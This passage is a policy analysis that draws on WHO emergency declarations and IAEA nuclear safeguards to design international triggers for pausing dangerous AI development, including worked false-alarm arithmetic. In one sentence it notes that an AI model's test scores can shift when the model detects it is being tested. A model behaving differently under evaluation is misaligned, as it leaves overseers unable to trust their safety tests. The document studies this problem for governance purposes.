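WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events* (*Annex 2*) requires officials to always report smallpox, wild polio, SARS and new subtypes of human influenza, without going through the questions. For cholera, yellow fever, Ebola and several other diseases, they must work through the questions every time. Gomez and colleagues modelled their criteria for AI incidents on this system.

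The current rules are in *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), a set of amendments adopted by the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body. A country must notify WHO within 24 hours after its officials have assessed an event. WHO (2023) recorded proposals from India, the United States, New Zealand, Russia and Malaysia to limit the assessment to 48 hours. The adopted text has no such limit, so a government can delay its report by delaying its assessment. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for reporting on riskier internal models has the same gap.

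WHO can act on reports from doctors, journalists or other governments without waiting for the country to report the outbreak itself. When WHO asks whether a report is true, the country must reply within 24 hours. If the country then refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other governments. But WHO generally keeps a country's own notifications confidential until the outbreak meets certain conditions.

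The Director-General consults the affected country when he or she thinks an emergency is under way. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General can declare an emergency without the country's consent. An Emergency Committee of outside experts gives advice, but the Director-General makes the decision. To count as an emergency, an event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The definition has no minimum number of cases or deaths.

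The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or tracing patients' contacts. The regulations define these as non-binding advice. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and the emergency ends when the event no longer meets the definition. An AI agreement could copy the expiry rule, so that somebody would have to justify extending the measures every few months.

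### A higher level, and a refusal

The 2024 amendments also added a higher alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and WHO has applied the amended text since 19 September 2025. A pandemic emergency must involve a communicable disease that has spread widely across several countries, is overwhelming their health systems, is causing substantial social or economic disruption, and needs a rapid response across the whole of government. A high risk of the first three is enough, so the Director-General could declare one before they occur. The main new duties concern fair access to vaccines and treatments, and fall largely on WHO. Governments agree to help "subject to applicable law and available resources".

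The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, so the older version still applies to it. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected that the amendments would give WHO too much influence over American health policy. The text gives WHO no power to order a government to do anything, and affirms states' sovereign right to make their own health laws. But an official alarm puts pressure on a government even when the advice is optional, and the administration presumably wanted to avoid that pressure. Governments could refuse an AI convening trigger for the same reason.

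### The record since 2009

The table covers seven emergencies and omits at least two others, over polio in 2014 and the Zika virus in 2016. The polio emergency was still in force eleven years later, although an emergency is supposed to be an extraordinary event.

| Emergency | Declared | Known at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | Fewer than 50 confirmed cases | About 18,500 confirmed deaths. Later estimates for the first year run from about 150,000 to 575,000 |
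| Ebola in West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 1,711 cases and 932 deaths | More than 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths |
| Ebola in eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | About 2,500 cases and 1,700 deaths | 3,470 cases and 2,287 deaths in all |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | Nearly 8,000 confirmed cases and 170 deaths | About 7 million reported deaths |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | More than 16,000 cases and 5 deaths | About 87,000 cases and 140 deaths by May 2023 |
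| Mpox, centred on Congo | 14 August 2024 | More than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths in Congo that year | WHO ended the emergency in September 2025 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed cases and 246 suspected | 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November |

H1N1 is the usual example of a false alarm. In June 2009, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, WHO raised its influenza alert to the highest level and declared a pandemic. The declaration activated vaccine contracts that some governments had signed in advance, an early case of an automatic trigger. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. Egypt ordered the slaughter of its pigs, which were not spreading the virus. Most patients recovered without treatment, and in 2010 the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of spreading unjustified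 fear and wasting public money. In 2011, a review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, reported that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing, but criticised WHO for describing pandemics inconsistently and keeping its advisers' names secret.

WHO was right that the virus would spread around the world, but its alert levels measured only spread, and the public thought they measured severity. A trigger based on the speed of AI research would invite the same misunderstanding, because research can double in speed without anything dangerous happening.

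After that criticism, WHO raised its next big alarm too late. Guinea reported Ebola in March 2014, and WHO waited more than four months to declare an emergency. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press showed officials worrying that a declaration would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies. In 2015, an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, called the delay unjustifiable. Within weeks of the declaration, the United States promised troops to help build treatment centres in Liberia, and the UN set up its first emergency health mission. But the panel found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not asked for.

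The Emergency Committee advised against declaring an emergency over Ebola in eastern Congo in October 2018 and again in April and June 2019. By June the disease had reached Uganda. The committee thought a declaration would bring little benefit and might lead other countries to restrict travel and trade. It changed its advice in July, after a case in Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border. A week later, the World Bank announced up to $300 million for the response. Saudi Arabia stopped issuing visas to Congolese pilgrims, and Rwanda briefly closed its border.

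The regulations don't list the side effects of a declaration among the criteria for an emergency, but the committee weighed them anyway. Scientists on an AI panel would face the same temptation. If they knew that a finding would halt an industry, they might demand more evidence than the agreement requires. The agreement could reduce this risk by having the panel rule only on whether the threshold has been met and giving a different body the power to grant exemptions.

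In January 2020 the committee split almost evenly over whether to support declaring an emergency for the new coronavirus, which then had fewer than 600 confirmed cases, nearly all in China. A week later there were more than ten times as many, and the committee supported a declaration. It didn't recommend travel restrictions, but the next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up to review the pandemic, found in 2021 that WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier. The panel was more critical of the response after the declaration, and called February a lost month. Many governments delayed longer than the committee had, taking strong measures only after WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, almost six weeks after the declaration. By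 then there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The word "pandemic" had no legal force under the regulations at the time.

The committee was still divided over mpox in July 2022, with nine members against declaring an emergency and six in favour. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, declared one anyway, the first time anyone had done so without the committee's support. The United States declared its own emergency 12 days later, and richer countries bought most of the vaccine. Cases then fell quickly. The low death toll could mean that the six were wrong, or that vaccination and changes in behaviour worked. A successful pause in AI development would leave the same doubt, because its opponents would call it a false alarm if nothing bad happened, and nobody could know what would have happened without it.

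### An early alarm in 2026

In May 2026 Tedros acted faster still, declaring an emergency over Ebola in Congo and Uganda before the committee had met. No Director-General had done this before, according to WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with him that the outbreak was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) explains why only ten laboratory-confirmed cases suggested a much larger outbreak. Eight of the first 13 samples from Congo's Ituri province had tested positive. Two travellers from Congo had also fallen ill in Uganda's capital within a day of each other, with no apparent link between them, so there were probably many more cases that nobody had found. There was no approved vaccine or treatment for this species of Ebola virus.

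This was quicker than the 2014 declaration, but genetic evidence later indicated that the virus had been circulating since mid-February, three months before the alarm. The first known patient was a nurse in the city of Bunia, whose case dates from 24 April. *Message of Independent Panel Member Dr. Joanne Liu* (Liu, 2026) reports that health workers missed the virus and that local tests could detect only the Zaire species of Ebola, so samples had to travel more than 1,000 miles. Tests for dangerous AI could fail in the same way, by looking for the kinds of misbehaviour that testers already know and missing a related kind.

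Congo had 344 confirmed cases by 3 June, according to the medical journal commentary *Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and more than 5,500 by 22 August. The Independent Panel's *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026), published a hundred days after the alarm, called it the fastest-growing Ebola outbreak ever recorded. Donors had pledged $1.3 billion for a response that planners expected to cost $518 million, but had paid out only $333 million. Treatment had received about $750,000 of the $66.5 million it needed. Fighting and attacks on health workers made the response harder. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that Tedros extended the emergency on 18 November, when 5,678 people had died in Congo.

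Uganda faced the same virus after the same alarm, and ended its outbreak on 27 August with 20 cases and two deaths. It had far fewer cases to begin with, no war in the affected area and long experience of Ebola. The AI equivalent of that experience would be companies that have practised shutting down a model and officials who know whom to call. Without such preparation, a trigger might achieve little even if it fires in time.

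### Why a country might keep quiet

On 17 May, WHO advised countries not to close their borders or restrict travel or trade, partly because people would then use unmonitored crossings. The next day, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred entry to foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, although WHO's declaration had not listed any cases in South Sudan. On 22 May, in WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), Tedros formally advised against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers from the affected countries. The United States kept its ban, and CDC's *Order* (2026) lists renewals in June, July and August. By November, US rules barred anyone who had recently been in Congo, including American citizens, from flights to the United States, according to The Rio Times' *Anyone Who Was in Congo Can't Fly to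 the US* (2026).

Uganda had followed the regulations. In June, Tedros praised it for reporting its cases openly and urged other governments to lift their restrictions. By then Canada, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Jordan and the Bahamas had also imposed restrictions, according to The Observer's *Ebola* (2026). Uganda had 19 confirmed cases, none of them originating in the community, but its officials complained that alarm abroad was hurting tourism. South Africa had a similar experience in November 2021. Its scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and reported it promptly, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa.

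Governments that restrict travel may be acting rationally. In October, travellers who had passed through Uganda tested positive in Kenya and Nigeria, and one of them was known to have been in Congo. Xinhua's *Uganda bars travelers with DRC travel history from transiting* (2026) reports that Uganda then barred people who had been to Congo from passing through. A government that closes its border may get some protection, or at least look firm to its voters, while most of the harm falls on the country that reported the outbreak. The regulations require governments to give WHO their reasons for restrictions that go beyond its advice, but set no penalty for ignoring that advice.

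A small calculation shows how this discourages honesty. Suppose that restrictions would cost a country 10 and foreign help would be worth 2, so reporting an outbreak leaves it 8 worse off. If it stays silent and the news gets out anyway, it loses the same 8 plus a penalty for concealment. With an even chance of discovery, silence is the better choice unless the penalty is more than 8. If the chance of discovery is 80 per cent, a penalty of just over 2 is enough to make honesty the better choice. Independent sources of information can therefore greatly reduce the need for heavy penalties, which is why WHO's right to act on reports from doctors and journalists matters. Lifting the restrictions would work better still, because a country that expects help and no punishment has little reason to hide an outbreak.

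AI companies and the states that host them have similar reasons not to report failures. A company that watches its models closely will find more failures than a careless rival, so it is penalized for its diligence if each report brings lawsuits, lost customers and a halt to its work. A government may also hesitate to report a failure by its leading company if other states could respond by banning the company's products. The invented five-state agreement removes part of this problem because its pause stops every company, so the one that reports doesn't fall behind its rivals. But the pause also gives all the companies an interest in none of them reporting.

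States could promise not to restrict a company's products for, say, 30 days after it voluntarily reports a failure, unless the failure is still doing harm. They could also punish concealment much more heavily than the failure itself. Both rules would need more force than WHO's travel advice. Outsiders would also need their own ways to learn of failures, through testers inside companies, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty on victims to report. But victims don't always know about a failure. The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI told it.

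### How often an alarm is right

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of new AI models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 5 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous and the test catches 180 of them. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 safe models. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27 per cent, are right.

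False alarms become rarer if every flagged model takes a second, independent test of the same quality and only a model that fails both triggers an alarm. The second test flags 162 of the 180 dangerous models and about 25 of the 490 safe ones, so about 87 per cent of alarms are right. But the two tests together catch only 81 per cent of all dangerous models, and the number missed rises from 20 to 38.

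Health officials already recheck alarming reports and correct them when they are wrong. When WHO announced the Ebola emergency on 17 May, it listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, then corrected the statement after a second test came back negative. A case in a city that size would have been far more frightening than one in Ituri province, so the result was worth checking.

The calculation assumes that the two tests make different mistakes. If half of the first test's false alarms had a cause that also triggered the second test, 245 safe models would fail both, and only 40 per cent of alarms would be correct.

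How far to trust an alarm also depends on how likely danger was beforehand, and governments disagree about that. Two governments in an earlier example put the chance of danger at 2 and 60 per cent. After one positive test, the first should raise its estimate to 27 per cent and the second to 96 per cent. They still disagree, but whether this matters depends on how sure each has to be before it acts.

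### How sure to be before acting

A government doesn't need to think that an alarm is probably right in order to act on it. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no danger, and L the net cost of a miss, meaning the harm that action would have prevented less what the action would have cost. If p is the chance that the danger is real, acting gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It is worth acting when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

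p > C / (C + L)

In the earlier example, slowing down cost 100 and prevented 1,000 of harm, so C is 100 and L is 900. A government should act if it puts the chance of danger above 100 / 1,000, or 10 per cent. A single positive test takes both governments above that threshold, although the doubtful one thinks the alarm is probably false.

Cheaper responses need less evidence. Suppose notifying other governments and watching a model more closely costs 1 and prevents 100 of harm if the danger is real. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. If only a longer halt costing 300 could prevent the full 1,000 of harm, its threshold would be 30 per cent. The table applies these three thresholds to the models in the calculation above.

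| Test results | Chance that the danger is real | Responses that are worth their cost |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the first test | 0.2% | None |
| Fails the first test, passes the second | 3.7% | Notification and monitoring |
| Fails the first test, no second test yet | 27% | Notification, monitoring and a short pause |
| Fails both tests | 87% | All three, including the longer halt |

A model that fails one test and passes the next still deserves watching, because its chance of being dangerous is nearly twice the average. A short pause between the tests is also worthwhile, and ends if the model passes the second. This only works if the first step can be undone. A company can restart a training run after a week with little loss, but nobody can recall stolen weights. Governments can also fail to undo a reversible step, as with the American travel ban of 18 May, which was meant to last 30 days.

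WHO grades its alarms informally. Between January 2013 and February 2014 it followed 273 events and listed only 56 of them on the website where it alerts national officials, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Glossary 5C Health Emergency Simulation Exercise*. It declared no international emergencies in those 14 months. These steps short of a declaration let WHO look into many doubtful events without causing alarm. Its recommendations in May 2026 also varied with the risk, which it rated very high for Congo, high for Uganda and the neighbouring countries, and low for everyone else.

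However, there is no formal step between the website and a full emergency. Stocking's panel suggested an intermediate alert in 2015, and the committee that split over COVID-19 in January 2020 also asked WHO to consider one. When governments amended the regulations in 2024, they added a level above the emergency but none below it, so a divided committee still has to choose between a full emergency and no emergency. The stepped version of the five-state agreement avoids this problem.

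### When people stop responding

Each false alarm also makes the next alarm less effective. Suppose that companies release 50 frontier models a year, that 2 per cent are dangerous as before, and that each false alarm leads a tenth of the companies still complying to stop. A trigger that requires one failed test would raise about 12 false alarms in five years, and about 28 per cent of companies would still comply. A trigger that requires two failed tests would probably raise one false alarm or none, and about 94 per cent would still comply.

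The protection each trigger offers after five years is the share of dangerous models it catches multiplied by the share of companies that still respond. For the single test this is 90 per cent of 28, or about 25 per cent. For the double test it is 81 per cent of 94, or about 76 per cent. The double test therefore protects people better in the long run, even though it seemed worse on the first day. The rate at which companies stop complying is invented, and with a much lower rate the single test would protect people better. Compliance would probably also fall more slowly if a false alarm only meant some extra paperwork for companies, which is another reason to let a single test start the less burdensome steps and reserve the pause for models that fail both tests.

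Past health emergencies don't show how fast people lose trust, because other things also changed between alarms. The quarrel over H1N1 may have made WHO more cautious in 2014, but its officials' emails show that they were also worried about the affected countries' economies. Fineberg's committee thought WHO had further damaged its reputation by withholding its advisers' names, which made it look as if it had something to hide. An AI panel could publish its members' names and interests from the start, and explain after each alarm what it had known at the time and what turned out to be wrong.

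## What nuclear safeguards show about acting on a finding

Nuclear safeguards come closer than any other system to the full sequence that an AI trigger would need, from a measurement to a declared breach to collective action. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows only five members to have nuclear weapons. The rest promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. A finding can go to the UN Security Council, which can order every country to impose sanctions, whereas governments only receive advice when the head of WHO declares an emergency.

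### How the IAEA turns a danger into a number

Nuclear inspectors check whether enough material is missing that it could make a bomb, because they can't measure how likely a country is to build one. Their unit is the "significant quantity", which the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The 2022 edition gives the same quantities. Each quantity has a goal for how soon inspectors should detect its loss, based on how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

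| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make the metal parts | Goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from most other forms | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

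Uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The detection goals come from the 2001 edition. The one-month goal was still in use in July 2025, when the agency reminded Iran that a check was overdue, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The IAEA also sets in advance the rates of missed losses and false alarms it will accept. In the 2001 edition, inspectors plan their measurements to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss where they need high assurance, and a 20 per cent chance where they need little. They usually hold the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent or less.

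The check itself is a piece of bookkeeping:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg. It should have 90 kg left, but inspectors find 84. The missing 6 kg could be theft or measurement error, since every weighing is slightly off and some material sticks in the pipes. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors should raise the alarm only when the shortfall is more than 1.645 times the standard error of the whole calculation. To also catch an 8 kg theft nine times out of ten, they need a standard error of at most 8 / (1.645 + 1.282), or about 2.7 kg.

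Some plants can't achieve that. Reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel, typically can't account for 0.5 to 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through them, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005). For a small plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, that is 4 to 8 kg, or up to one significant quantity. With a standard error of 8 kg, the test above would detect the theft only about 26 per cent of the time. Inspectors therefore also use seals, cameras and surprise visits.

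The numbers are partly conventions. Technical advisers proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Cochran argues that the quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, since a technically advanced state could make a small weapon from 1 kg of plutonium. He also notes that a month is longer than a state needs to make the metal parts, but too short for diplomats to stop it. The quantities have stayed the same. Governments can evidently work with a disputed number for decades, but an AI threshold left unrevised for that long would be useless.

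### Why plutonium is easier to measure than a model

Two competent laboratories that weigh the same piece of plutonium will get nearly the same answer, and weighing the plutonium doesn't change it. The weight is also physically linked to the danger, because a chain reaction needs a certain amount of material. A score on an AI test has no such link to a disaster, and it can change with how much effort the testers make or whether the model detects that it is being tested.

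The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes slowly. Chips and training compute are the closest AI equivalents to nuclear material, and the draft halt agreement relies on counting both. But if algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by the same factor. If the same were true of plutonium, the significant quantity would fall from 8 kg to 1.3 kg in one year and to about 220 grams in two.

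Accounting for nuclear material works because theft reduces the amount that remains. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original file intact, so an inspector could find every file in a data centre in place and still miss the theft. Inspectors would have to look for signs of copying, such as unusual data transfers, and transfer records are much easier to falsify than the physical weight of nuclear material.

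### From an inspector to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, lays out what happens when inspectors find a breach. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the process as a series of steps, and politics can enter at every one.

| Step | What the rules require | Where politics enters |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Report any non-compliance to the Director General | A state can reject individual inspectors, and in practice can keep all of them out |
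| Director General | Pass the report to the Board of Governors | He or she can describe a "failure" or a "breach" and leave the word "non-compliance" to the Board |
| The Board's finding | Decide whether non-compliance has occurred, and tell the state to remedy it | The Board consists of 35 governments, which vote |
| The Board's report | Report the non-compliance to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly | The article sets no deadline |
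| Security Council | Decide what to do, if anything | Any of the five permanent members can veto action |

The Board has a lot of room for judgement. "Non-compliance" still has no accepted definition, according to *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022), a study of how the agency uses its main legal terms. Carlson takes it to mean a serious breach that bears on the purpose of the agreement. A vague term lets the Board deal with complicated cases, but it also lets governments treat similar cases differently.

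Under paragraph 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may report a state to the Security Council if the IAEA "is not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. The Board doesn't need evidence of a bomb, and a state can't escape a report by withholding information from inspectors. Carlson explains that the negotiators wanted a standard of proof that inspectors could meet in practice.

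An AI agreement could copy this rule almost word for word. Anthropic strengthened its protections in 2025, and OpenAI slowed work on Astra in 2026, because neither could rule out that its model had crossed a threshold. Under paragraph 19, though, the Board "may" report, whereas it "shall" report after a finding of non-compliance. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would have to choose between the two words, and a government that expected its own companies to be investigated would prefer "may".

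### How long action has taken

By 2022 the Board had reported six countries: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The table covers five of them, with two entries for Iran, and also includes South Korea, which the Board chose not to report.

| Case | First evidence | Board's finding | Security Council's response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Inspections after the Gulf War, from May 1991 | July 1991 | Condemned Iraq in August 1991 | About two months to the finding, three to the response |
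| North Korea | Samples that contradicted its declaration, September 1992 | April 1993 | Asked it to cooperate in May 1993. Imposed sanctions in October 2006, after a nuclear test | Seven months to the finding, 14 years to sanctions |
| Libya | Its own announcement, December 2003 | March 2004 | Welcomed its decision to disarm, April 2004 | Three months to the finding, four to the response |
| South Korea | Its own disclosure, August 2004 | None | None | Three months to the Board's decision not to make a finding |
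| Iran | Exiles revealed two secret sites, August 2002 | September 2005, reported in February 2006 | Imposed sanctions in December 2006 | Three years to the finding, more than four to sanctions |
| Syria | Israel bombed a suspected reactor, September 2007 | June 2011 | None | Nearly four years to the finding |
| Iran again | Unexplained uranium traces and poor cooperation, from 2019 | June 2025, reported in September 2026 | Old sanctions returned in September 2025 by a separate route | Six years to the finding, seven to the report |

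The Board acted fastest when the country wasn't resisting. Iraq had just lost a war, and the Security Council had already ordered it to disarm. Libya confessed and asked for help, so the Board reported the case to the Security Council for information only and praised Libya's cooperation. In the slow cases, the government denied the accusation and had allies on the Board or the Security Council. The response to an AI finding would probably be slow too, because the accused company's government would deny the finding and ask for more tests.

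The length of these delays also depends on whether they are counted from the start of a secret programme or from its discovery. Iraq and Libya had both run secret programmes for years while the IAEA inspected the sites they had declared. North Korea is the clearest case in which the agency's own measurements gave the first sign of a problem. The country had declared a single extraction of about 90 grams of plutonium, but chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples showed that it had extracted plutonium several times. In other cases, the first clue came from a war, exiles, foreign intelligence or the government itself. After Iraq's programme was discovered, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to safeguards agreements that gives inspectors more information and wider access. AI inspectors who saw only the models and data centres that companies declared could miss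 undeclared ones in the same way.

North Korea also shows how little a finding can achieve. When the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Board voted on 1 April, quickly by its standards. But China opposed sanctions, and the Security Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea left the treaty in 2003, and the Council did not impose sanctions over its nuclear programme until after the country tested a weapon in 2006.

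In South Korea's case, the IAEA's Board had to decide how much weight to give a small breach. South Korean scientists had secretly extracted about 0.7 grams of plutonium in 1982 and enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium in 2000. The Director General called the failure to report this a matter of serious concern. In November 2004 the Board's chair noted that the amounts were small and that South Korea had cooperated, and the Board made no formal finding. The plutonium was less than one ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, so the decision looks sensible on its own. Yet in 1992 the IAEA had told the Security Council about roughly 100 milligrams of plutonium in Romania, about a seventh of what South Korea extracted, after a new Romanian government asked it to investigate the old one.

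Inspectors use the significant quantity to plan their work. It was never a threshold for a finding by the Board, which can make one over a few milligrams or decline to make one. This is a warning for anyone writing an AI threshold, because a treaty that defined one precisely but left the declaration to a vote of governments would give them much the same discretion.

### The finding of June 2025 and the war

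On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's many failures to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites amounted to non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted. Israel attacked Iran the next day, hitting several nuclear sites, and the United States later joined in. Such an attack takes far longer than a day to prepare, so preparations must have begun before the finding, but Iranian officials accused the agency of helping to justify the attack.

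The finding did not concern Iran's most dangerous material, a declared stock that before the attack held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At that level it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, which is a short technical step from 60 per cent. Iran's 2015 deal with the major powers had limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, but safeguards agreements don't cap it. An AI agreement could have the same gap if a company could be in breach for failing to report a harmless model but not for openly developing a dangerous one.

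The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants, but they also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites and that the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. By then the agency had gone 17 months without checking material that it aims to check every month. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the agency was also "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has not let it inspect.

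Bombing data centres to enforce an AI agreement, which the draft halt agreement allows as a last resort, would probably cause a similar loss of information. The bombing would destroy chips, but copies of a model could survive elsewhere, and the inspectors who might have found them would have left.

The Board took another 15 months to report its finding to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, calls this report mandatory and lists the five meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which the Board postponed it. Each time, members wanted to give Iran longer to cooperate. At the last of these meetings, the Board repeated its finding but said only that it was ready to address the "timing and content" of the report, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*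 (2026).

The Board finally voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes the step as largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Iran's representative called the resolution a "political tool" and suggested that inspections were impossible during the country's continuing war with the United States and Israel, which had resumed in February (Associated Press, 2026). The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, has said there is no technical obstacle to inspections. At a Security Council meeting in October, he urged Iran to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

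The four Western governments say that the Board's patience achieved nothing. They aren't neutral, and one of them was fighting Iran at the time. An earlier report might also have achieved nothing, or it might have pushed Iran to leave the treaty. Still, the delay shows that the word "shall" was not enough to make the Board act without a deadline. An AI treaty could require that the inspectors' report go automatically to every member if the governing board has not reported a finding within seven days.

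### Snapback, a trigger that a veto can't stop

UN sanctions on Iran had already returned through a separate mechanism, known as snapback. The 2015 deal lifted the sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's nuclear work. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them, so the negotiators wrote into Security Council resolution 2231 that sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

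Normally, the UN Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto to impose sanctions. Under the snapback rule in the Iran nuclear deal, any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If the resolution failed, even because of a veto, the sanctions returned automatically, and no member could veto their return.

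France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025 and offered to support a delay if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four votes. The sanctions came back on 27 September, 30 days after the notice. According to a statement on behalf of Britain, France, Germany and the United States, this restored six earlier Security Council resolutions (Kitsell, 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*).

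The Council had taken more than four years to impose sanctions after the disclosures of 2002, so 30 days was quick by comparison. But snapback was automatic only after a government decided to trigger it. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had left the deal, and the three European governments waited years to respond with snapback. They acted when they did partly because their right to use it would expire on 18 October 2025.

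The United States had tried to use the mechanism in 2020. Most Council members said that a country that had left the deal could no longer use it, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. An AI agreement with a similar clause would have to specify who can start the process, and whether a state that has itself broken the agreement keeps that right.

Russia and China refused to accept the result in 2025 too. Russia calls the return of sanctions illegal and argues that there is no legal basis for further action because resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The day after the Board's vote in September 2026, the two countries opposed a push to reactivate the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026).

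Russia and China have been more successful in blocking the monitoring of sanctions. Snapback also revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but the members proposed by the UN Secretary-General were never approved. On 17 September 2026, the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 Security Council members supported, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The sanctions remain in force, but no UN panel reports on who breaks them. France has said it will study ways to enforce them. One option is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that replaced a similar panel on North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024.

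The reversed vote protected the sanctions but not the people who would check on them. An AI agreement would need to protect both, for instance by giving inspectors a permanent mandate and having the parties approve a reserve list of inspectors when they sign.

Snapback also had the advantage of restoring sanctions that the Council had agreed on years earlier, so nobody had to negotiate their wording in 2025. An AI agreement would lack this advantage at first, but states could create it by agreeing on a full set of limits for AI companies and suspending them on the day the treaty took effect. In the five-state agreement, a confirmed score of 60 per cent would then end the suspension within 72 hours unless four of the five governments voted to extend it. A single government could not prevent the pause. It also could not impose one without a finding from the scientists, which would reduce the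 risk of a government using the rule to harm a rival.

Even a well-designed rule doesn't ensure the target complies. More than a year after the sanctions returned, inspectors still can't get into the bombed sites. The war makes it impossible to tell how well sanctions would have worked without it.

### An IAEA for AI

Several people, including OpenAI's leaders in 2023, have suggested an AI agency on the same model. Belfield (2024) sets out one of the more detailed plans in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a Cambridge University paper released more widely in July 2025. National governments would first regulate their own companies. Companies would have to give notice of large training runs and, later, submit a risk assessment or obtain approval before starting them. Auditors would check how data centres use their chips, and independent testers would examine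 models before release.

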